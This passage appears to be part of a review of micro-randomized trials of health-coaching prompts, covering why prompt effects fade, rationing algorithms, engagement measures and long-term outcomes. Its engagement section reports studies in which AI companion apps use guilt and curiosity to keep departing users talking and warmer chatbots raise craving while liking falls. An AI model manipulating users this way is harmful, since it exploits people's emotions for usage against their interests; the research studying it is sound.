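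The decline also appears when researchers measure the outcome over a whole day. Figueroa, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in University Students*, studied 93 students for six weeks. At first, sending any text raised that day's count by 729 steps, but the effect then shrank. The early gain seemed to come from motivational messages (717 steps, p = .083). Messages that only gave feedback on the student's steps had an estimated effect of 276 fewer steps, which was far too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

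### Steps after a prompt and steps after silence

The effect of a prompt can shrink because people walk less after getting one or because they walk more without one. The effect can therefore decline in the same way whether users ignore the coach or no longer need it.

The published HeartSteps coefficients allow a rough check of why the effect declined. They show that the half-hour step count fell overall by 0.011 a day on the log scale. Because the app sent a suggestion at 60% of available decision points, this overall decline and the decline in the effect together imply that steps after a suggestion fell by about 0.018 a day, while steps when no suggestion was sent hardly changed. This looks more like people ceasing to respond than like people learning to walk unprompted. However, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* advises against interpreting the overall coefficient,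 because it comes from a working model that may be wrong.

*Modeling the decreasing intervention effect in digital health* (Gotzian, 2020) starts from the observation that participants' total daily steps did not fall even as their response to suggestions weakened. Its model combines habituation to the notification with a slower process in which walking is rewarding and so leads to more walking. A steady daily total is weak evidence for this second process. Three suggestions a day, each as effective as on day 0, would add about 500 steps to the daily total. That total can easily vary by more than 500 steps from one day to the next, so the loss of those steps might not show.

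### Explanations that compete with habituation

Habituation and burden are easy to confuse because both grow with the number of prompts. Someone who has habituated barely notices a prompt arrive, while someone who feels burdened notices it and minds the interruption, whatever the message is about.

A prompt's effect may fade because the user has learned to act without it, which would be a success for the coach. A woman who has formed a habit of walking at lunchtime goes out on days without a prompt too, so the prompt adds nothing. The HeartSteps analysis would have captured only part of this, because the app treated anyone who was already walking as unavailable. If she set off at 12.25, five minutes before the decision point, the analysis would exclude her walk.

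A prompt's effect may reach a ceiling when someone already walks about as much as her lunch hour allows. Percentages can also suggest a ceiling where there is none. Suppose a prompt always adds 100 steps, but steps without a prompt rise from 250 to 500 over the trial. The effect falls from 40% to 20% when expressed as a percentage of steps without a prompt.

When everyone in a trial starts together, the change of season can weaken the effect of a prompt. If they start in September, the last weeks are darker and colder, and a suggestion to go outside is less attractive. Season is unlikely to explain the decline in VALENTINE, because patients joined over 17 months and reached their second month at different times of year.

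The average effect can also fall when nobody's response has changed. Imagine 100 users, half of whom walk 60 extra steps after a prompt and half of whom never respond. The average effect is 30 steps. If 25 of the responsive users stop wearing their watches, they become unavailable, and the average among the remaining 75 falls to 20 steps. VALENTINE counted a patient as available only if the patient's watch had recently recorded a heartbeat, which was true at 76% of decision points.

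Prompts can also arrive at the wrong time. In a toothbrushing trial, the system timed its prompts for 70 days by the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and some brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt came. This figure covers the whole trial, so it does not show whether routines drifted away from the schedule or the stated times were wrong from the beginning. Either way, a prompt to do something already done will have little effect, and an analyst might mistake this for habituation.

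### What to randomize to tell them apart

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when researchers randomize something besides the individual prompt.

| Explanation | What to randomize | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | a change of wording or sound, with the same number of prompts | the response returns after the change |
| Burden | many or few prompts in recent days | many prompts weaken the response even to new kinds of message |
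| Learning to act unprompted | a final period without prompts | people still walk more than a group that never had prompts |
| Ceiling | the hour of the prompt | the effect lasts at hours when the person usually sits |
| Season | the date on which people start | newcomers respond as weakly as long-standing users in the same week |
| Changing set of available users | many or few prompts in recent days | many prompts make responsive users unavailable, while those who remain respond as before |
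| Poor timing | fixed or regularly updated prompt times | the effect lasts only when the times are updated |

A rest period is a useful first test because it rules out several explanations at once. Suppose 200 people have used a walking coach for four weeks. Researchers randomly choose 100 of them to get no prompts for two weeks, while the others continue as before. In week seven everyone gets prompts again, and a prompt adds 60 steps in the rested group and 15 in the other. Weather and time since joining were the same for both groups, so neither can explain the gap. Habituation or burden could still explain it, because a rest relieves both.

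*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* is a protocol for a trial that sends heart patients messages in months 4–6 and 10–12 of a longer study. A stronger response in month 10 than in month 6 would suggest that the messages' effect recovers after a break. The evidence would be stronger if a randomly chosen group also got messages during the gap, to show how patients respond without a break.

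To separate habituation from burden, researchers can change the messages while keeping the number of interruptions the same. But if the response improves, the new messages may simply be better. To test for this, researchers can stagger the switch. Half the users, chosen at random, start with set A and switch to set B in week four, while the other half get set B from the start. In week four, both groups get the same messages, but the second group has already had them for three weeks, so a stronger response in the first group must come from novelty.

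People may habituate to the buzz of a prompt rather than its words. VALENTINE drew on 284 different texts, and its effect still faded. A coach based on a large language model could write a new sentence every time and still reach the user through the same wrist vibration. To test this explanation, researchers would need to randomize changes to the sound or vibration separately from changes to the words.

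In principle, every micro-randomized trial varies how many prompts people have recently received, because chance gives some people more than others. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, used this variation in data from the first HeartSteps trial and found that a suggestion appeared to have a smaller effect on people who had recently received many. But everyone starts a trial with no recent suggestions, so low counts are more common early in the trial, and the analysis tested one variable at a time. Part of the apparent effect of recent suggestions may therefore be an effect of time in the study.

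Chance also produces only a narrow range of doses. At a probability of 0.6, someone who was always available would average 21 suggestions a week and get between 16 and 26 in about 19 weeks out of 20. These weeks provide little evidence of how she would respond to five suggestions a week. A better test would be to randomly vary her schedule, with one prompt a day in some weeks and four a day in others.

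In a final period without prompts, a user will walk as much as before if the prompts had already stopped working or if she has learned to walk without them. To tell these cases apart, the trial has to compare her walking with that of people who never had prompts, so it needs such a group from the start.

*Text Messaging for Exercise Promotion in Older Adults From an Upper-Middle-Income Country* compared a group that received texts for 12 weeks with a group that did not. During those weeks, the texted group exercised 1.21 more times a week. Twelve weeks after the texts stopped, the difference was 0.74, with an interval from −0.30 to 1.76, so all of the benefit may have lasted, or none of it. *Evaluating Causal and Noncausal Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Adults*, a pilot with self-report data from 27 people, found no significant difference from baseline in either message group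 four weeks after the texts ended. Groups this small cannot show whether people have learned to exercise without prompts.

### Algorithms that send fewer prompts when the response drops

A developer may want to counter the decline before knowing what causes it. HeartSteps V2, a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure, used a learning algorithm that adjusts the chance of a walking suggestion separately for each person. The team hoped the effect would stop fading if the app sent fewer suggestions when a person's response weakened.

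The algorithm keeps a running total called the dosage. At each of the five daily decision points, it multiplies the previous total by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received any suggestion since the previous decision point. For someone who gets three suggestions a day, the dosage settles around 12. After three days without suggestions it falls to 5.6, and after a week to 2.0.

The algorithm then compares the estimated number of steps a suggestion would add now with the estimated number that would be lost later because the suggestion raises the dosage. It updates the first estimate every night from the person's own data. The chance of sending the suggestion is the probability that the gain exceeds the loss, limited to between 0.1 and 0.8.

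Suppose the estimated gain from a prompt is 0.20 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the dosage is low and the estimated loss is 0.05, the gain exceeds the loss with probability 0.93, and the upper limit reduces the chance of sending to 0.8. If several days of frequent prompts raise the estimated loss to 0.25, the chance of sending falls to 0.31. If the person then stops responding and the estimated gain falls to zero, the probability drops below 0.01, but the lower limit keeps the chance of sending at 0.1. The limits let the algorithm detect whether the person's response returns, and they leave enough randomness for researchers to analyse the trial.

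Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users built from the first trial's data. For 29 of the 37 simulated users, it earned a higher total reward than an algorithm that accounted for only the next half hour. This comparison favours the new method because the simulation shared its assumption about how dosage weakens the response.

In all three rounds of the simulation, the tuning procedure set the algorithm to count each decision point 90% as much as the one before. At that rate, steps lost a week from now count about 2.5% as much as steps lost today. The algorithm can hold back prompts after a busy weekend, but it gives almost no weight to a loss of interest a month away.

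The first pilot users exposed other problems. Participant 7 responded strongly at first and received many suggestions. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start lowering the chance of sending a suggestion until 16 July. For participant 4, the estimated benefit dropped below zero while the chance of a suggestion stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which meant one to two a day. The team judged this too many for someone who gained nothing from them and began to revise the algorithm.

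Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describe a separate year-long trial, HeartSteps II, that also uses a learning algorithm for its walking suggestions. A full year takes each participant through every season, so the trial can help test season as a rival explanation. Comparing the HeartSteps trials would not show whether rationing works, because the participants, the technology and the messages all changed across the four deployments (*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026).

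### Modelling recovery directly

The HeartSteps V2 dosage treats all suggestions alike. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) instead gives each type of message its own level of freshness, which falls when the system uses that type and recovers when it doesn't. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Standard bandits assume that each option stays as good as it was, so they tend to settle on one message and repeat it.

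In one of their simulations, the freshness $x$ of a message type changes like this:

$$x_{t+1}=0.6\,x_t-u_t+0.5$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the system uses that type at turn $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the model keeps $x$ between 0 and 1. The chance that the message succeeds is $1/(1+e^{-(0.2+0.6x)})$. Starting from a completely fresh message, two uses in a row and a rest look like this:

| Turn | Freshness | Chance of success if used | What the system does |
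|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 69% | uses it |
| 2 | 0.10 | 56% | uses it again |
| 3 | 0.00 | 55% | rests it |
| 4 | 0.50 | 62% | rests it |
| 5 | 0.80 | 66% | rests it |
| 6 | 0.98 | 69% | can use it again |

A single use removes most of a message type's freshness, and three turns of rest restore nearly all of it. The algorithm has to estimate each type's starting freshness and lasting appeal from the user's responses, and it picks the type that would be best under optimistic estimates. In practice, it rotates the messages and reuses an old one when its freshness has probably returned.

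Mintz and colleagues also ran a simulation based on a weight-loss trial with five categories of daily message, such as knowledge and social support. Their algorithm produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next best one. This is a large gain, but the simulated patients habituated and recovered exactly according to the model the algorithm was built on. In the original trial, everyone also got the same message on the same day, so a category's apparent strength could partly reflect the weather or the day of the week. The result shows how much a coach could gain by rotating messages if that model is right. The randomized rests and changes of wording would test whether people recover in this way.

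Later work adds limits that a real coach would face. *Non-stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics and Knapsack Constraints* (2024) gives the algorithm a fixed budget, so it has to consider how much of that budget each action uses as well as how much the action's effect has faded. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) requires enough statistical power for researchers to detect the messages' effects afterwards.

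All of these algorithms are built on the assumption that too many prompts caused the decline. If the real cause is winter or a new job, sending fewer prompts won't restore the response, though it will bother the user less. To find out whether rationing helps, researchers have to randomize people between whole policies. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes a 24-week trial with three groups, which received messages chosen by an algorithm, messages chosen at random, or the app alone. For a rationing algorithm, the most informative comparison group would get the same total number of prompts at random times, so that any advantage would have to come from the algorithm's timing.

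## Whether prompts keep people using a coach

A prompt can get people to open a coach that night without keeping them as users a month later. The fullest test of both effects comes from Drink Less, a UK alcohol reduction app that lets users record their drinks, set goals and plan for difficult situations. The standard version sends one message a day, at 11 am, asking users to complete their mood and drinks diary. In *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) report that half of 19,233 earlier users had stopped using the app within 22 days. In the same records, use naturally peaked in the evening, when people with a history of harmful drinking are also most at risk, so the team chose 8 pm for its test messages.

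In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) analysed 566 new users who joined a trial in early 2020. All wanted to drink less and had answers to a standard questionnaire that indicated excessive drinking. The app randomly assigned them to three groups. In the micro-randomized group of 349 people, each person had a 40% chance of getting no message at 8 pm on each of 30 nights, a 30% chance of getting the usual diary message and a 30% chance of getting one of 30 new messages, such as "Setting a doable goal can help you drink less." A second group of 120 people got the usual message at 11 am every day, and a third group of 97 got no messages.

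In the micro-randomized group, people opened the app between 8 and 9 pm on 3.6% of nights without a message, and about equally often with the usual message (13.1%) as with a newly worded one (12.2%). After adjustment for age, recent use and other background variables, a message made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app (95% interval 2.9 to 4.3).

The gain looks smaller over a whole day. People opened the app within 24 hours about 35% of the time when they were sent a message and 28% of the time when they weren't. A message added about 7 percentage points over the day, compared with about 9 in the first hour. Roughly a quarter of the extra people who opened the app in that hour would have done so later anyway.

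The researchers counted someone as disengaged from the first day of any run of at least seven days without opening the app.

| | Daily message at 11 am | Random messages at 8 pm | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 120 | 349 | 97 |
| Median time to disengagement | 11 days | 11 days | 7 days |
| Disengaged by day 23 | 69% | 66% | 73% |
| Median number of sessions in 30 days | 10.5 | 9 | 6 |
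| Median length of a session | 36 seconds | 35 seconds | 43 seconds |

Time to disengagement did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .42), and 68% of all users had disengaged by day 23. But the trial was too small to rule out an effect of messages on how long people stay. The team had planned for 400 people in each fixed-policy group, enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives daily messages a 4-point advantage over none, with an interval from −8 to 16, so a 10-point benefit is still possible.

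### How a strong prompt can have a weak effect on retention

The figure of 3.5 means 3.5 times a small number. Someone in the micro-randomized group could expect about 18 messages in 30 nights. If each message raised the chance of opening the app that day by 7 percentage points, together they would add a little over one day of use in the month. That would probably have little effect on how long people keep using the app.

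This sum is only a rough guide because, as Lin and Qian stress, the effect of one message is not the same as the effect of a whole policy. Daily messages might help people form a routine or annoy them into deleting the app. Neither effect would show up in the hour after a single message, so the trial needed the two fixed-policy groups.

The definition of disengagement also favours prompts. Someone who taps a message once a week and closes the app three seconds later never counts as disengaged, while someone who gets no messages has to remember to open the app. The definition can also be too strict, since a user who stops for a week and then returns still counts as having disengaged.

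### Why the trial does not rule out habituation

The estimated effect of a message on opening the app hardly changed over the month. It was multiplied by 0.993 each day (95% interval 0.975 to 1.012), but even small daily changes compound over the 29 days from the first night to the last.

| Daily change | Effect of a message on the last night, if it starts at 3.85 times |
|---|---|
| 0.975 (lower limit) | 1.8 times |
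| 0.993 (estimate) | 3.1 times |
| 1.012 (upper limit) | 5.4 times |

The data are therefore compatible with an effect that lost half its size in a month and with one that grew by 40%. The team had planned for 1,200 people in the micro-randomized group to detect a change over time, but it got 349 because 40% of users did not consent, fewer people than expected downloaded the app, and another trial was due to start. The interval excludes the steep decline the team had assumed in planning, a factor of 0.911 a day, but it does not exclude a slower decline that would still matter to a designer.

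The same data provide some evidence that the effect of messages weakens over time. In *Incorporating nonparametric methods for estimating causal excursion effects in mobile health*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2023) counted how many screens people viewed between 8 and 9 pm instead of whether they opened the app. The effect of a message weakened significantly with the number of days since download under two of their three estimators, but the third did not detect this. Liu and colleagues conclude that users seem to habituate. People might well keep opening the app when the message arrives but look at less of it each time. However, the result is not strong evidence because it depends on the choice of estimator, and a decline in screen views could have any of the other causes discussed in the last section.

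Bell and colleagues also checked whether a message worked less well when the person had received one the night before. The estimated reduction was 5%, but the interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 37% increase. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* repeats the check with odds ratios and also finds no significant difference. Even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about habituation, which could build up over weeks whether or not a message came the night before.

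### Longer trials with JOOL and HeartSteps II

*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier, larger and longer trial, which followed 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial well-being app, for 89 days. Its users, mainly office workers, rate their sleep, energy, eating and so on each day. On days when a user was available, the app picked one of six times and decided by a coin toss whether to send a message fitted to the user's recent ratings. A message made users 3.9% more likely to complete their ratings in the next 24 hours (interval 1% to 8%). In Drink Less, a message made users 26% more likely to open the app within 24 hours.

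Bidargaddi and colleagues found no significant change in the effect from week to week (p = .84). They describe the effect as sustained and suggest that such messages can slow disengagement, but the evidence for both claims is weak. On the log scale, the effect was 0.04 and the interval for its weekly change ran from −0.01 to 0.01. Over 12 weeks, a weekly change at the lower end of that interval would eliminate the effect, and one at the upper end would quadruple it. The trial also had no group that received no messages throughout, so it could not show whether messages kept anyone using the app.

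The participants were also a selected group. Of 3,300 people with the app on their phones, the researchers excluded the 62% who did not have notifications enabled. The app also sent fewer prompts to people who had stopped using it, down to about one decision point a fortnight after 30 days of inactivity. This was considerate, but it means that active users supplied more of the decision points behind the estimates.

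HeartSteps II, the year-long walking trial, ran long enough to study engagement over months. But Spruijt-Metz and colleagues gave the app to every participant, so the trial also lacks a group without prompts. De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, used its data to model how messages, app use and walking were related from day to day. They fitted a separate model to each of ten participants. All ten viewed more pages in the app on days with more messages, and five of them also walked more on days when they viewed more pages. The direct link between messages and steps was, if anything, slightly negative.

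The results don't establish that messages increase walking by getting people to use the app, because the researchers assumed in their models that app use leads to walking. People may instead open the app more on days when they have been active. The researchers also chose these ten people because they were missing less than 40% of the data on the main measures, and acknowledge that the ten may have been more engaged than other participants. The models therefore describe people who kept using the app, and can't show what made others stop.

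### How departures distort later results

Randomizing each prompt does not make the people in week six of a trial comparable with those in week one, because some may have left. The average effect can fall when people leave, as in the last section's example of responsive users who stopped wearing their watches, but it can also rise.

Suppose a walking coach has 100 users. Its prompts get half of them to walk 60 extra steps and irritate the other half, who walk 20 fewer. The average effect is 20 extra steps. If the prompts lead 40 of the irritated users to delete the app, the average among the remaining 60 rises to about 47, although nobody's response has changed. A developer who looked only at current users would wrongly conclude that the prompts were getting better.

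A prompt can also affect whether researchers get the outcome at all. A woman who finds the 12.30 prompt annoying may take off her watch, so her steps go missing more often after prompts than after silences. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2024) offers a correction for missing outcomes. It requires a good model of either which outcomes go missing or what their values would have been, and it assumes that the recorded data explain why outcomes are missing. If nothing in the data reflects her annoyance, the correction will not remove the bias from her missing steps.

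When the outcome is opening the app, a simpler solution is to keep people who have stopped using it in the analysis and count them as not opening it, as Bell and colleagues and Bidargaddi and colleagues did. This is correct, since nobody can open a deleted app, but it can make the ratio between opening rates with and without a message look misleadingly stable. Suppose that people open an app after 20% of messages and 5% of the times when no message is sent, and then half of them delete it. Across the whole group, the rates fall to 10% and 2.5%. A message still makes opening the app four times as likely, but the gain has dropped from 15 percentage points to 7.5. The fairly steady ratio in Drink Less could likewise have hidden a fall in the number of people the messages still reached.

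Session length is similarly hard to interpret. People in the Drink Less group without messages had slightly longer sessions, and Bell and colleagues wonder whether unprompted use is more attentive. It may be, but messages also bring in people who would not otherwise have opened the app that day, and their brief visits would lower the median even if the messages had no effect on anyone else's attention.

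### Whether engagement is worth measuring

All these trials treat more use as a good result, at least in the analysis. This becomes riskier when software chooses messages by how much use they produce. *Thompson sampling for zero-inflated count outcomes* (2023) develops learning algorithms of this kind and applies them to the Drink Less data, where the outcome is the number of screens viewed. An algorithm with that goal would favour a confusing message that made people search through several menus over one that sent them straight to a useful plan.

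Some companion apps, which offer conversation and friendship with an AI character, use emotional pressure to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user, chat briefly with characters on six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so an app can evidently hold a friendly conversation without them.

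De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity accounted for part of the increase. Some of the more forceful replies made people angry, and they wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use after any reply. In the conversations the researchers coded, 75% of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to leave.

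In a further experiment on these tactics, people read a short exchange with an app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. Replies that were needy or that pretended to hold the user back by force made people more inclined to quit, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, did not. These answers were about an imaginary app, so they are weak evidence of what people would do over months. Still, they suggest that a company could track both minutes of use and how many users quit, and find nothing wrong with its most effective tactic.

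The companion experiments each covered a single conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 UK adults in a four-week study. The researchers adjusted a language model to five levels of relationship-seeking and randomly assigned each participant one version, to talk with for five to ten minutes on weekdays. The warmer versions expressed emotion, talked about themselves and showed an interest in forming a bond, while the colder ones were formal and avoided this.

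The trial distinguished between liking the AI and wanting more of it, which usually but don't always go together. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among those with the warmer versions. By the end of the month, those people were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they did not find the AI more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so part of it may have been a reaction to the ending.

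Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Random variation in people's ratings could account for many of these cases, because there are only four combinations of rising or falling liking and wanting. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. Dropout is unlikely to explain this, because 91% of those who started finished the month and dropout did not differ between the groups. However, the researchers paid people to take part, so the trial can't show who would have kept using the AI unpaid.

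A company that judged a coach by return visits would count a user as a success even if she wanted more conversations but liked them less. It would need to ask her whether she still liked them and measure whether they helped her.

A developer could answer that a coach can't help someone who has stopped using it. This is a fair point, especially given the Drink Less figures. A person who stops using the app after three days, before setting a goal or recording a week's drinks, has probably gained little from it. Bell and colleagues say they studied engagement for this reason, and they argue that even opening the app gives people a chance to benefit.

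But this argument supports a minimum amount of use, and gives no reason to prefer 40 sessions to 20. Bidargaddi and colleagues warn that pushing people to track themselves very often could add to their stress. They prefer the idea of "effective engagement", meaning enough use to change the behaviour, an amount that may differ from person to person. The Drink Less trial could not establish how much use was enough. People filled in their drink diaries days late or not at all, and the researchers judged the entries too unreliable to show changes in drinking.

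A team could instead decide before a trial what a user has to do to get the benefit, such as set a goal and record her drinks for two weeks. It would then count how many people in each group did this, and ignore any further use. It could also send anyone who stops one short question asking whether she gave up, found the app annoying or no longer needed it.

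## From the next hour's response to lasting benefit

For a health coach to have lasting benefit, its prompt has to lead to an action soon afterwards, the person has to repeat that action for weeks or months, and the repeated action has to improve her health. The outcome in Drink Less was opening the app, which comes before even the first action. A trial that measures only the next half hour tests the start of this process, so researchers who infer lasting benefit from it are assuming that the later steps follow.

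*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* lists several ways a prompt can succeed at first but fail in the end. One is that the immediate effect may be too weak to matter. A HeartSteps suggestion added about 35 steps, so three a day would add 105 steps, or about a minute of walking. That is about seven minutes a week, compared with the HeartSteps goal of 150.

People may also compensate by walking less at another time. The paper mentions this possibility but does not estimate how often it happens.

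Or the theory behind the coach may be wrong. BariFit, the trial for people who had had bariatric surgery, sent reminders to log food, on the theory that logging helps people control what they eat and so keep their weight down. If participants log every meal but eat as before, the reminders have succeeded in getting them to log without helping them control their weight.

### No change in the next hour, more activity after six months

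myBPmyLife is a useful test of the chain because its researchers measured nearly every link. The trial enrolled 602 people who said they had high blood pressure, from a university health system and community clinics in Michigan. Everyone got a smartwatch and a home blood pressure monitor. Half of them, chosen at random, also got a six-month program, which consisted of an app with goals and feedback, and notifications about activity and salt.

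Within the program group, the system randomized each person again at four decision points a day. Each time, it had a one-in-eight chance of sending an activity notification and the same chance of sending a dietary one, so people got about one notification a day. The system tailored activity messages to the weather and the person's mobility, and dietary messages to their shopping day and their confidence in choosing low-sodium food. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) analysed 187,517 decision points from 287 people in this group in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, which also gives the main results of the whole program.

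| Outcome | Comparison | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| App use in the next hour | dietary notification or not | 1.96 times as likely (1.81 to 2.10) |
| Searches for low-sodium food in the next hour | dietary notification or not | 2.13 times as many (1.73 to 2.53) |
| Steps in the next hour | activity notification or silence | 1.01 times as many (0.98 to 1.04) |
| Lower-sodium food choices in the next 24 hours | dietary notification or not | 0.93 times as many (0.83 to 1.04) |
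| Daily steps at six months | program or control | 489 more (22 to 956) |
| Daily sodium at six months | program or control | 285 mg less (108 to 462) |
| Systolic blood pressure | program or control | no greater reduction |

Dietary notifications increased app use. The effect was largest at the start and weakened over time, but it lasted all six months. Golbus and colleagues chose the app-use outcomes after the trial, so these results are exploratory, though an effect this large and precisely estimated is unlikely to be due to chance.

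The result for steps is more informative than most null results because its interval is narrow. People took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so the upper limit of 4% is about 18 extra steps. Activity notifications came about every other day, so even at that limit they would add only about nine steps a day through walking in the next hour. That is less than 2% of the program's estimated 489 steps, and below that estimate's lower limit of 22. Walking straight after a notification therefore probably explains little of the program's increase in steps.

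The one exception was that an activity notification raised the next hour's steps by 4% (0% to 8%, p = .03) among people who were less active to begin with. The effect was small and came from one of several subgroup analyses, but it fits the possibility that the other participants had little room to improve. The average participant already walked 7,408 steps a day.

The result for food choices is weaker evidence because people had to record their choices in the app, and some may have eaten less salt without recording it. However, the notifications produced no increase even though they sent people to the app and gave them an extra chance to record something, which should have made the notifications look more effective than they were.

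Golbus and colleagues offer two explanations for why the program worked although its notifications seemed not to. The app itself may have changed behaviour through its goals and feedback, while the notifications mainly brought people back to it. Or the notifications may have changed behaviour later than the researchers looked, for instance by slowly teaching people which foods are salty. The trial cannot show which explanation is right because everyone in the program group had both the app and the notifications.

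A developer with these results could claim that the program as a whole helps people walk more and eat less salt. The daily totals at six months account for anyone who walked more after a notification but less later that day, which step counts for the next hour do not. But the developer could not claim that the notifications caused these improvements, or use the doubled app use as evidence that people were healthier.

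### Better habits without lower blood pressure

The myBPmyLife trial did not detect the last link, and neither did MyHEART, a trial for adults aged 18 to 39 with uncontrolled high blood pressure. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *MyHeart ResearchSummary* reports that people in the MyHEART program ate less sodium, became more active and checked their blood pressure at home more often than the control group. However, blood pressure fell in both groups and did not differ between them at six or 12 months.

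A program has less to add when the comparison group also improves. Golbus and colleagues cite BP Home, a trial in which over 2,000 patients measured their own blood pressure, some with an ordinary monitor and some with one connected to an app. Systolic pressure fell by more than 10 mm Hg in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

Self-monitoring may not explain why blood pressure fell in both groups. Golbus and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of over 7,000 patients in which self-monitoring alone had no effect on blood pressure at 12 months, while monitoring combined with counselling or systematic changes in medication lowered it. Some of the fall may come from treatment by the patients' own doctors. Some may also arise because people join such trials when their readings are unusually high, and later readings tend to be closer to their average.

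*A systematic review and meta-analysis of digital interventions targeting lifestyle factors* pooled 12 trials and found that systolic blood pressure fell by 2.9 mm Hg more with digital programs than in control groups (interval 1.7 to 4.1). A single trial can easily miss an effect of that size. If systolic pressure varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg, a trial with 300 people in each group would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect, and it would need about 420 in each group to have an 80% chance.

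*Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* summarizes a trial in which 333 adults with high blood pressure used either a conversational AI coach or a plain tracking app, both with a home monitor. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mm Hg lower with the coach than with the app, with an interval from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. The coach may have had no effect or may have worked as well as the average program in the pooled trials.

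### VALENTINE's early rise in steps and its clinical result

In the first 30 days, VALENTINE's texts to heart patients raised step counts over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit users and 10% among Apple Watch users. Researchers also compared patients in the larger program, which included the texts, with a control group that had cardiac rehabilitation and a smartwatch but not the program.

Golbus, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 220 patients in *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*. The main outcome was the change after six months in how far patients could walk in six minutes, a common test of physical capacity. This change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .28).

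| Change, program compared with control (95% interval) | Apple Watch users | Fitbit users |
|---|---|---|
| Six-minute walk at 3 months | 9 m less (−45 to 28) | 66 m more (16 to 115) |
| Six-minute walk at 6 months | 31 m more (−8 to 70) | 7 m less (−63 to 48) |
| Daily steps at 6 months | 69 more (−879 to 1,017) | 958 fewer (−2,207 to 290) |

Fitbit users walked more after texts in the first month and showed a gain of 66 metres at three months, which is large enough for a patient to notice. Both effects then faded. The extra walking may not explain the gain, because Apple Watch users also walked more after texts in the first month but had no gain at three months. Their best estimate came at six months, when the Fitbit users' gain had gone. Chance could produce such a pattern when researchers make several comparisons in small groups.

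The texts also probably added too few steps to explain a 66-metre gain in a six-minute walk. If VALENTINE's patients walked about as much in an hour as the people in myBPmyLife, a 17% increase would be 78 steps per text. At 0.9 texts a day, that is 70 extra steps a day, about 1% of the patients' daily total. The program also included exercise-planning messages about every other day and an app for setting goals. If the gain was real, either could have contributed to it.

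However, the clinical result does not rule out a real early effect from the texts. The intervals for daily steps are far too wide to detect a difference of 70 steps. Only 169 of the 220 patients completed the walking test both at the start and at six months, which Golbus and colleagues say left the trial too small for its main question. Atluri also describes how the system changed the texts after days 30 and 120 to suit the next phase of rehabilitation, which may be another reason their effect faded.

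### Measuring delayed effects and compensation

A micro-randomized trial can also look for effects later than the next half hour. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, give the example of an afternoon message that suggests a student do something other than drink or smoke. It may change nothing in the afternoon, but she might remember it in the evening. They define the effect of a prompt on a later outcome, which for HeartSteps can be written as

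$$\beta_k(t)=E\left[\,Y_{t+k}(\text{past},1,\text{schedule})-Y_{t+k}(\text{past},0,\text{schedule})\;\middle|\;I_t=1\,\right]$$

Here $k$ is the delay, counted in decision points, and "schedule" means whatever the trial sends under its randomization rules between the prompt and the outcome. $k=1$ gives the immediate effect, and $k=4$ gives the effect of a lunchtime suggestion on the half hour after the after-dinner decision point. Researchers can estimate each delayed effect with the weighted and centered method by replacing the next outcome with the later one.

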